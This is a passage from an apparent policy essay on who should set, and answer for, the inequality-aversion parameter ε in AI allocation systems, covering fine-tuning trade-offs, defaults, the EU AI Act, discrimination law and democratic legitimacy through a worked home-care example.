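Gans has a separate result for language models, because fine-tuning changes which answers a model gives. Suppose a developer trains a model on a score r_w, which uses weights w on several qualities, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. The trained model then gives answer z with probability

$$\pi_w(z)\propto\pi_0(z)\,e^{\,r_w(z)/\lambda}$$

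where π₀(z) is the original probability.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the other 0.5 and 0.9. A developer who puts 80 per cent of the weight on helpfulness rates them 0.80 and 0.58. After training on these ratings with λ = 0.05, the model gives the more helpful answer about 99 per cent of the time. A deployer who puts 80 per cent of the weight on harmlessness would rate the same two answers 0.50 and 0.82, so the trained model's answers would average about 0.50 by the deployer's rating. The deployer could have drawn several answers from the original model and picked the one rated 0.82.

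Under the theorem, such a loss always occurs if the two weightings favour different answers and λ is small enough. At λ = 0.5, the model in the example would give the more helpful answer only 61 per cent of the time, so the deployer would lose less. The comparison also assumes an ideal chooser who sees every possible answer and scores it correctly. If everyone wants the same weighting and the developer measures it correctly, training on it improves the model's average result. Neither theorem covers a conditioned model, which learns from many weightings rather than one or none.

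### When building preferences in is better

The argument for waiting assumes that users can apply their preferences without effort. Gans cites radiologists who knew that an AI system's probabilities were reliable but often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. In his model, he therefore assumes that using a system takes effort, that the effort rises with the amount of information the system provides, and that users can ignore the system.

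Suppose a plain system would improve a worker's decisions by 10 units but take 8 units of effort to use, for a net gain of 2. A system with preferences built in would improve them by 7 units and take 3 units of effort, for a net gain of 4. Building in preferences is better here because it saves 5 units of effort and loses only 3 units of value. If the worker gets busier and each unit of effort counts twice as much, she will ignore the plain system, but the other will still give her a net gain of 1.

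This reversal holds only if the user has to work with whatever the system displays. As Gans points out, a designer can often train without preferences and then simplify the display, for example by showing a few risk bands or a recommendation. ARMMAN's managers could choose ε once for the whole programme, and a health worker would receive a list of names, as she does now.

### From predictions to ε

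Whether Gans's argument for waiting applies to ε depends on what the system learns. It seems to apply to SAHELI, because SAHELI's estimates of how mothers respond to calls don't depend on ε, so ARMMAN could use a new value when drawing up the list of mothers to call.

Setting the inequality-aversion parameter ε after training is poorly suited to systems that learn directly which actions to take. A policy trained to maximise the total has ε = 0 built in, so it is not a neutral starting point. When Siddique and colleagues adjusted such a policy while it was running, the worst-off crop still got almost nothing.

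Even a system that only makes predictions may not be neutral, because with limited capacity it will tend to learn most about the more common groups of mothers. It could make its largest errors on a small group that a high ε is supposed to protect. A developer should check the system's accuracy for that group before relying on a later adjustment.

The closest experimental evidence concerns fairness between groups. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that adjusting predictions after training matched methods that build fairness into training almost exactly. Deployers may also be unable to change how a model is trained. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a vendor may retrain only on its own schedule, or may sell predictions without revealing how it built the model.

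### How people use adjustable settings

A setting gives people little control if they never change it. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, found that preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The effect varied a lot between studies.

ChatGPT is a more recent example. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to pick one from a menu. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that 7 per cent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users used one each day. After GPT-5 started choosing for them, the figures rose to 24 and 7 per cent respectively. Wider access may explain some of the increase.

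People review a setting when somebody shows it to them. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave. Although 92 per cent agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, 47 per cent edited it, most of them slightly.

The power to overrule an algorithm is a weak safeguard if professionals hardly ever use it, and they differ widely in how often they do. Spanish police use the VioGén system to score the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from her partner. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still put the figure at about 95 per cent. A judicial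 review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that the system had put 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

American judges depart from algorithmic advice more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, in which judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Seeing the score did not significantly change their error rates. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that the Virginia tool did not improve public safety as its designers had expected. But in a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant details that it did not have.

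These officials were deciding individual cases, and none of the studies examined how people choose ε. Setting one ε for a whole programme avoids inconsistency between cases, but a health worker who knows something important about one mother can't act on it unless the programme also allows exceptions.

### When the person adjusting stands to gain

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to tell a machine what to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose the honest end. A second experiment gave almost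 the same results.

The dial let people ask for a profitable result without spelling out the lie. A clinic that wants a better average may likewise find it easier to lower ε from 1 to 0.2 than to write down which patients will lose care. The experiment's stakes were tiny and its dial offered profit openly, so the 15 per cent does not predict how clinics would behave. But the result is a good reason to show, beside any ε setting, who would lose under it.

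In organ allocation, where the stakes are higher, about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in the United States went to patients outside the official order in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 did by 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. For kidneys, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* links the trend to more complicated logistics and to pressure from regulators, who judge the organisations that recover organs partly on how many get transplanted.

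Skipping down the list can keep a kidney from going to waste. However, *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that the national network doesn't track whether transplant programmes had a clinical need to depart from the order or simply chose to. Without that record, an outsider can't easily tell good judgement from self-interest.

### A default and a permitted range

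In a mixed arrangement, the developer or a regulator would set a default ε and a permitted range, and the deployer would choose within that range. ChatGPT does something similar for how long its model thinks. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a slider that paying users can move up for harder tasks.

How much choice a range gives depends on the policies available. Policy A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), ranks above policy B, with outcomes (6, 6, 5), until ε reaches about 0.85. A range from 0 to 0.8 therefore leaves the deployer no real choice, because every value in it selects A. A range from 0 to 1 does leave a choice, because the values above 0.85 select B. The same ranges work differently for the earlier options X, with outcomes (3, 3, 30), and Y, with outcomes (2, 12, 14):

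| Permitted range of ε | Choice between A and B | Choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | Always A | X up to about 0.72, then Y |
| 0 to 1 | A up to about 0.85, then B | X up to about 0.72, then Y |
| 1 to 2 | Always B | Always Y |
| 0 to 3 | A up to about 0.85, then B | X, then Y, then X again above about 2.44 |

As the last row shows, checking only the two ends of a range can mislead. A regulator should therefore check which policies a range allows, and check again whenever the developer changes the policies on offer.

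If deployers rarely change the default, it will matter more than the range. With a range from 0 to 1, most deployers would end up with policy A if the default were 0.5 and policy B if it were 1. A regulator that did not want to choose between the two policies could forbid defaults and require each deployer to pick one after seeing the results of both.

A regulator can also require a particular option to be available. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to let people turn off personalised content. A similar rule could require vendors of allocation systems to offer at least one policy that is nearly the best at ε = 1.

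A deployer could have more freedom to change ε in one direction than in the other. Spanish officers can raise a VioGén score but not lower it. Similarly, a clinic that benefits from a low ε could be allowed to raise the default without approval but not to lower it. ε would still need an upper limit, because values close to maximin can be very wasteful. The deployer should record the reason for every change and who gained or lost from it, which would also help settle who is liable for the new setting.

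## Who answers for the results under each arrangement

A log of changes to ε is of little use unless someone has to answer for them. Accountability for ε means that an identifiable person or body must explain the choice, faces consequences if it was a bad one, and can change it. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), an Austrian study of automated decisions in organisations, uses a common definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. This definition requires an actor to account for its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a council, that can impose consequences. The power to change the value is an additional condition, needed because even a full explanation does not by itself change later allocations.

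Suppose a European city uses a vendor's AI system to schedule publicly funded home-care visits. For three residents, it can choose policy A, which gives them 9, 9 and 2 visits a month, or policy B, which gives them 6, 6 and 5. The third resident, Ana, lives so far out that one visit to her takes as much staff time as two visits to either of the other two, so both policies use the same total staff time. With ε at 0.4, the system picks A, and Ana complains. It would have picked B if ε had been above about 0.85.

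### Many hands

Ana's carer, who came only twice and did not choose ε, tells her the schedule comes from the city. The city's care manager says the vendor's system produced it, and the vendor's engineers say they built what the city ordered. All of them may be right. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that this problem of many hands makes blame hard to place because the people closest to the harm are often not the people who made the decision.

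*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews with software engineers suggesting that people who build AI components take responsibility only for the parts they directly control. But the effect of ε depends on several parts. In the earlier example, adding ten points to every outcome makes the Nash rule switch from B to A, so a supplier that rescales its predictions can change the schedule without changing ε. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar risk in a hospital, where a routine update to a program that scores surgical risk can affect how closely a second, unaltered program monitors patients after surgery.

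*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the organisation using a system may not know about a risk its suppliers created because the suppliers keep the information confidential, don't know about the risk themselves, or supply components that create it only when they interact. Under the paper's approach, each party's share of responsibility would depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The vendor and the city would usually share responsibility for ε, because the vendor knows how the system responds to different values and the city knows the residents.

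Philosophers also discuss a "responsibility gap", in which an automated system does harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reviews proposed remedies, including holding the AI system itself responsible, which has met a lot of opposition. The gap seems narrower for ε than for behaviour that nobody could foresee, because somebody set it to 0.4, or wrote an objective that implied that value, and could have checked its effects.

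The city should first find out whether ε is the cause. It can rerun the schedule with any errors in Ana's data corrected, and then with the same data at other values of ε. Her complaint is about the data if correcting her address gives her five visits, and about whoever set ε to 0.4 if only a higher ε does.

### One complaint under four arrangements

If the vendor fixed ε in training, Ana will still complain to the city, which can't explain a value it didn't choose. The reason for the choice, if anyone wrote it down, is in the vendor's files, and Ana has no contract entitling her to see them. The vendor can change ε in its next version, but that may take months and would affect its other customers. Until then, the city can add visits by hand or cancel the contract. Having one party responsible for the value therefore helps Ana less than it might seem, because she can't reach that party.

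If the city chose 0.4 itself, the care manager can tell Ana why and change it before the next schedule. Ana can also go to the council, an ombudsman or a court. This arrangement offers the quickest remedy of the four, but responsibility is unclear if the vendor supplied 0.4 as the default and the manager left it alone. The manager can say the vendor recommended it, and the vendor can say the city was free to change it. A log that lists only changes would have no entry for this decision. The city should have to sign for the value it uses, even when it is the default.

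Suppose instead that a ministry requires 0.4 for all home care. The vendor and the city can both reply that they obeyed the law. Ana can ask the city to correct a mistake in applying the rule, but to attack the value itself she has to persuade the ministry or go to court. She would probably have a good public record to work from, including a draft, comments and the ministry's reasons. A court would usually ask whether the ministry had the power to set the value and considered what it had to, and not whether 0.9 would have been fairer. Voters can get a value withdrawn, as happened to the American distributional weights, but one resident has little influence over an election. (If the ministry set only a default and a range, it would answer for the limits and the city for its choice within them.)

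An assembly that recommended 0.4 will probably have disbanded by the time Ana complains. She can read its briefing papers, the questions it considered and the votes, and may learn more about the reasons for the value than under any other arrangement. But nobody can fine or dismiss the 40 members, who were drawn by lot, and few people would agree to serve if they could be punished for the result. The body that adopted the recommendation has to answer for it. If the city promised in advance to follow the assembly, it gave up the power to change the value on its own, so it should tell Ana when the next assembly will meet and how her complaint will reach it.

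In all four cases, the city is the party Ana can find, so it should answer her first and get whatever it needs from the vendor or the ministry instead of sending her to them. It also needs to assign someone that job. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The code doesn't cover home care, but the city could likewise name one manager who is responsible for ε and a separate office that checks the results.

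### The EU's AI Act in late 2026

The AI Act splits duties between a provider and a deployer. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* defines a provider as one that develops a system or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that built its own system would be both a provider and a deployer.

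Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems. One list of these, Annex III, includes systems that control access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and publicly funded care very probably qualifies as an essential service. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines to influence regulators without strictly binding them.

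The dates changed in July 2026, when the amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force. For Annex III systems they are now:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design requirements and technical documentation | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | 2 December 2027 |
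| Explanation of an individual decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation still applies from its original date, since it is not among the provisions postponed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether Ana could use the right today. If the city's system is on the market before that date and its design does not change significantly, she might have to wait until August 2030.

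A city that adjusts ε could become the provider and take on the vendor's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the city puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

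Schnurr, whose paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, discusses a very similar case, in which an employer uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights for job applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and Schnurr asks regulators to clarify whether it counts as a substantial modification.

Who counts as the provider after a change to ε probably depends on which values the vendor assessed. If the vendor assessed every value from 0 to 2, it foresaw a move from 1 to 0.4 and remains the provider, but if it assessed only 1, the same move could make the city the provider. Schnurr points out that vendors decide how broad the assessment is, and therefore who bears the burden of a later one. A vendor that wants to avoid responsibility has a reason to assess a single value and still leave ε adjustable.

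Once the city replaces the vendor as the system's provider, the vendor must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The July amendment lets authorities fine a vendor that doesn't.

Under a separate test for general-purpose models, someone who modifies one becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a city fine-tuning a chatbot would be unlikely to reach. But if the city turned the chatbot into a scheduler for home care, it would become the provider of that high-risk system.

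Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. The city would have to describe who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them, but it would not have to state ε or compare A with B. The EU's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire for these assessments, and could easily include ε and the comparison in it.

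A deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone (the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). If ε alone made the difference between two visits and five, it is very likely a main element, though the text doesn't settle this. As the deployer, the city has to give the explanation, but it may not know ε if the vendor fixed it, so it should insist on getting the value when it buys the system. People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue (the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, 2025).

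EU data protection law gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. The city could instead tell Ana that one more visit to her counts about 1.8 times as much as one more visit to either of the others, but takes twice the staff time.

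Ana can also complain to the national market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think somebody broke the Act (Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*), but choosing a low ε does not in itself break it.

### Discrimination and the duty to give reasons

Discrimination law may give Ana a stronger claim. Suppose the city has 100 groups of three residents like hers. An ethnic minority makes up 30 per cent of all the residents but 60 per cent of those in Ana's position. The average number of visits would be:

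| Schedule | Minority residents | Other residents | Gap | Total visits per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 9, 2) | 4.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 4) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 18 |
| B (6, 6, 5) | 5.3 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 17 |

The power mean does not depend on which person gets which outcome, so choosing ε = 0.4 is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. It could be indirect discrimination, which the EU's Race Equality Directive defines as a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Providing more visits in total is a legitimate aim. It is more doubtful that schedule A is necessary, because Ana can point to the middle schedule, which closes more than half the gap and loses two visits in twenty. A portfolio of tested policies would make such alternatives easy to find, which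 would help Ana challenge the city's choice.

A high ε can also burden a protected group. If the two better-served residents in each group mostly had disabilities, moving from A to B would cut their visits by a third.

Once Ana shows facts that suggest discrimination, the directive requires the city to prove that there was none, which is difficult without records. Her position would be weaker in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals can't sue over unintended racial disparities under Title VI, the main federal law on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

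The amended AI Act allows, under strict conditions, vendors and deployers to process data on ethnic origin to detect bias, but doesn't require deployers to do so. Equality bodies can get documents about a system through the market surveillance authority.

Public bodies often have to give reasons as well. In Germany, an authority that makes a discretionary decision in writing must normally state the considerations behind it. Those would seem to include how much total care to give up for someone in Ana's position, whether or not the city mentions ε in its letter.

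### What a useful record contains

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish a welfare function. Its closest requirement is that the provider describe in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for and how its parameters matter. Regulators can see this documentation, but residents generally can't. A vendor could also write "maximise total visits" without mentioning that this sets ε to zero.

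French law goes further for public bodies. A person subject to an individual decision made with an algorithm can ask for the parameters and their weighting as applied to their case. These parameters would probably include ε, although the law doesn't name it and has exceptions.

A useful record would be short. For Ana's city, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value in use | 0.4 |
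| Unit and zero point | Visits per month; zero means no visits |
| Who counts | 300 residents with approved care, each counted individually |
| Default | 1, set by the vendor |
| Permitted range | 0 to 2, all tested by the vendor |
| Last change | From 1 to 0.4 on 3 March, by the head of home care, to increase total visits |
| Results by group, before and after | Minority residents 5.3, then 4.3; others 5.8, then 7.7 |

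From this record, Ana can tell that she lost three visits a month because of a particular manager's decision. She can also tell that the city knew how the decision would affect minority residents, if somebody filled in the last row before the change. The city should add the version of any software that predicts outcomes, because an update can change the ranking while ε stays the same. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a system's automatic logs would be too short for this record, since people may notice a pattern only after a year or two.

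### Gaming and lawsuits

One objection to publishing ε is that people will exploit it. A resident with two visits who passed as having one would raise the weight on her next visit by 32 per cent at ε = 0.4, and would quadruple it at ε = 2. But people don't need the exact number to know that appearing worse off helps. Using an outcome that is hard to fake, such as the city's own count of visits, protects the system better than keeping ε secret. The objection is stronger when residents report the outcome themselves, as with life satisfaction. In that case, the city could publish ε but keep confidential how it checks the reports.

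Publishing the record would probably also lead to more lawsuits, and some managers might avoid measuring results by group so that nobody could use the figures against them. Some of those lawsuits would be worthwhile. In K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the state's method of setting care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities violated their right to due process. The state had at first withheld the formula as a trade secret, and the data behind it was badly flawed.

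A small charity could not afford many cases like that. It could publish the parameter's value and the results for large groups, and give the full record only to a regulator and people who complain. Someone in Ana's position could still check her own case.

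## Who has the standing to choose the value

A city that shows Ana the full record has accounted for its choice of ε, but she can still ask what gave a home-care manager the right to decide, for 300 residents, how much one person's visits should count against another's. A party has standing to choose ε if it has the right to make that decision, and its choice is then legitimate.

### Legitimacy, accountability and correctness

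In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about power: whether it serves a good purpose, whether its holder follows proper procedures, and whether the right person holds it. One of his examples is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central database of people's contacts would have helped human tracers but somewhat reduced privacy. The phone apps depended on a protocol from Apple and Google, and the companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. He leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance.

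A vendor could publish its ε, explain it and change it on request without having had the right to choose it. Good procedures don't supply that right either. Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. The Board's decisions often seem reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but its power comes from Facebook's own decision to create it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution. He argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs, and that transparency is different from democratic authorisation.

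A legitimate body can also choose badly. If Ana's city council voted for ε = 0.4 after a fair debate, she could call the value wrong and campaign against it, but she couldn't say that the decision belonged to someone else. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar argues that people who democratically authorise a decision-maker have a weaker complaint about its mistakes, provided it follows proper procedures. They still have some complaint, particularly if the mistakes always fall on the same few people.

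### Ownership and the consent of customers

The developer's simplest claim to standing is that it owns the system and its customers agreed to buy it. This may settle the matter between the developer and the city, but Ana was not part of that agreement.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. A scheduler that did exactly what the city wanted could be directly aligned and still leave Ana with two visits a month.

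Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that many alignment problems are conflicts between the people who set an algorithm's objective and the rest of society. He also suggests working out which weights on people's welfare would justify a policy, and reading those weights as a measure of who has power. If the city picks policy A, with (9, 9, 2) visits, over policy B, with (6, 6, 5), Ana loses three visits and the other two residents gain six between them. With fixed weights, this choice is justified only if a visit to Ana counts less than twice as much as a visit to either of them.

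Asking every affected person for consent to use their data would not help much. Kasy's example is a health insurer that buys patients' medical records. Each seller gains from the payment, and no single record makes much difference to what the insurer learns. But together the records let the insurer predict who will fall ill and charge those people more. A mother who withheld her listening records from ARMMAN would have almost no effect on SAHELI's predictions and none on ε.

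Ownership counts for more when the owner is giving away its own resources. *Governing the Algorithmic City* accepts that a person acting within a domain that is properly theirs needs no further authority. A charity that spends its own staff's time calling the mothers it considers neediest can fairly claim to be acting within such a domain. That claim would weaken if the mothers came to depend on the calls, for example because the state had closed its own advice service. The software vendor has no such claim because the staff time is not its own.

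### Expertise

Experts have a good claim to part of the decision. An engineer can work out which mothers would get calls at ε = 2, and a health researcher can find out whether a twentieth week of messages still does any good, but neither learns from this work how much more a week should count for a mother who has nearly stopped listening.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that if experts could prove a value correct, the proof would justify imposing it. No such proof is available, they say, because reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether moral questions have correct answers at all. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to provide a political justification instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

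Experts could reply by giving each moral view a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted value. Steingrüber and Baum take this reply seriously. For ε, though, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, as in the earlier example of the three judges, so an expert who chooses the unit determines which policy is selected.

Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfectly altruistic operator who carries out society's preferences. Even then, if the operator misreads those preferences or they change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". The risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct the error.

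### Being affected

Kasy wants the people a system affects in important ways to control its objective, at many levels of society and not only through national elections. This principle is attractive for ε because those people bear the losses, but it doesn't determine how much say each of them should get.

If Ana and the other two residents vote in their own interests, policy A beats policy B by two to one. A also wins, by six to three, if people get votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, because each of the three has three visits at stake. Whenever people vote this way between two options, the one with the larger total wins. A group that adopts this voting rule therefore sets ε at 0 before discussing it.

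Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that stakeholders negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, instead of having their preferences added up. The standards would be like the rules of the road for self-driving cars. People who could never agree on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences might still agree on such standards. Some stakeholders could have a veto. For example, copyright holders could refuse to allow a model that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

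Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer able to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially would have the incentive to do so. They expect such a project to end in "a tyranny of creator values". Standards that benefit each party depend less on anyone's goodwill.

Negotiation also has a hidden setting, the fallback if the talks fail. Suppose the three residents can also choose the middle schedule, (7, 7, 4). In John Nash's theory of bargaining, people settle on the option with the highest product of their gains over the fallback, and nobody accepts less than it.

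| If the talks fail | Product for A (9, 9, 2) | Product for (7, 7, 4) | Product for B (6, 6, 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any visits | 162 | 196 | 180 | (7, 7, 4) |
| Everyone gets four visits | Ana refuses | 0 | 4 | B |
| Schedule A continues | 0 | The others refuse | The others refuse | A |

Each fallback produces a different schedule, so whoever sets the fallback has most of the power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agreement may need a fair starting position, but don't say what makes one fair. If no agreement is possible, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, so somebody has to judge what those norms are. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, the parties can run separate systems. Ana and the other two can't do that, because they share carers.

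### Democratic authorisation

*Governing the Algorithmic City* argues that the authority to govern people comes from the community subject to that power, through democratic procedures. Without such procedures, some people rule over others who should be their equals, and the community doesn't shape the terms on which its members live together. A parliament could have an agency set ε for home care, and the agency's authority would come from the parliament, so the public need not vote on every parameter.

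*Democratising AI* (2023) argues that having a representative group make the final recommendations has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than only consulting stakeholders. It also warns against using "democratisation" to mean wider access. Letting every clinic set its own ε would spread power among clinics without giving any to patients.

By this standard, developers have little authority over strangers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies that set norms for speech and access on a huge scale as holding power "without recognized authorship". Abiri calls the lack of any democratic body with authority over AI's principles a "political community deficit". He notes that the constitution Anthropic drew up with about a thousand Americans in 2023 overlapped with the company's own by only about 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the choice of authors changes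 the text, but it doesn't show that those Americans had any right to choose for mothers in India.

One defence of democracy is that large groups choose better. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. If each has a 49 per cent chance, the majority of the larger group is almost certainly wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the theorem too, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which many supporters of democratic approaches doubt.

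They consider the argument from coercion more promising, but find gaps in it. An assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or go to a shop. Democratic procedures rest on values, such as equality between voters, that also need a justification. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on norms too weak to regulate much.

The point about coercion matters less for an allocation system than for a chatbot. *Governing the Algorithmic City* imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there gives orders or has to obey them, but we can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. SAHELI doesn't give orders either. A mother whose score is too low never gets a call, and she has no other list to join.

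Justifying the procedure is harder, but experts and owners have to do it too. Equal votes seem easier to justify to Ana than a vendor's property rights. People can still dispute an elected government's choice. Viscusi, for example, charged that the American weights expressed one administration's values. The assemblies that might speak for a wider public have so far mostly given advice.

### Systems that serve several countries

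*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that AI developers, the uses of their systems and the risks can all extend beyond any single government's jurisdiction. The people affected may therefore have no shared institution that could choose ε for them.

Korinek and Balwit argue that even a society that disagrees about a lot can have a partial ordering, which ranks only those options on which people generally agree. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts that ordering. Larger groups tend to agree on less. The four questions suggested earlier for an assembly, where the preferred option changes at ε of 0.85, 1.7, 3.7 and 0.36, illustrate this with invented ranges of opinion:

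| Group | Range of ε among its members | Questions on which everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 to 1.5 | 4 |
| Country | 0.5 to 2 | 2 |
| World | 0 to 5 | 0 |

Everyone in the last row would still prefer (9, 9, 3) to (9, 9, 2), since nobody loses. A rule that covered only such cases would be legitimate almost anywhere, but a scheduler couldn't use it to decide what to do about Ana.

An allocation system seldom needs one value of ε for the whole world. A vendor can sell the same conditioned model to cities in Austria and Brazil, and each council can set its own ε. The relevant group is the people who share the scarce resource, and they are usually far fewer than the people who share the software. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a public mandate gives a country's own AI model a democratic legitimacy that commercial systems cannot claim. For ε, public control of the setting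 would often be enough, and it would be much cheaper than building a national model.

Two cases remain difficult. Several countries might share a single stock of vaccines, and their governments would have to negotiate a single rule and decide whether to count votes by country or by population. Or a developer might fix ε while training a model that it sells everywhere. The lack of a common public is a strong reason to avoid the second case by leaving the value adjustable.

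### Minorities and rights

Even a city with a good council may keep choosing a low ε because most residents benefit from it. If people in Ana's position make up a third of the residents, they can lose every vote.

A constitution or a court could limit the council's choice. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as a common way to state a partial ordering, because rights guarantee certain things and leave the rest open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another protection, giving priority to the people a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

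A lower limit on ε does not reliably protect a person's rights. A limit of 1 rules out policy A when the alternative is B, but it would still allow a schedule of (14, 14, 2) over one of (5, 5, 5), because the geometric means are 7.3 and 5. Whether Ana keeps her visits therefore depends on how much the other residents gain, while a right is supposed to hold regardless of those gains. A limit on ε also can't prevent the council from placing the same ethnic group last every time, since the power mean depends only on the amounts, not on who receives them.

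Rights should therefore mainly limit outcomes, for example by guaranteeing four visits a month and forbidding discrimination. The council could then choose ε freely among the schedules that meet those limits. If the city can't afford four visits for everybody, a court that insists on them is in effect setting the budget. That is a reason to keep guaranteed minimums modest, but not to leave them to the majority, which has the most to gain from lowering them.

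### How much authority a system needs

For a private assistant that affects only its user, the question hardly arises. With one person in the calculation, the power mean is

$$W_\varepsilon(u_1)=\left(u_1^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}=u_1$$

for every ε, so there is nothing for a public body to decide. A benefits or triage system is at the other extreme, because it divides something vital among people who did not choose it and cannot go elsewhere.

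Lazar argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. He measures power by how strongly it affects someone, how much of their life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. Together with Steingrüber and Baum's point about leaving, this suggests a sliding scale for ε:

| System | Stakes | Ease of leaving | Affected people who are not users | Who should choose ε |
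|---|---|---|---|---|
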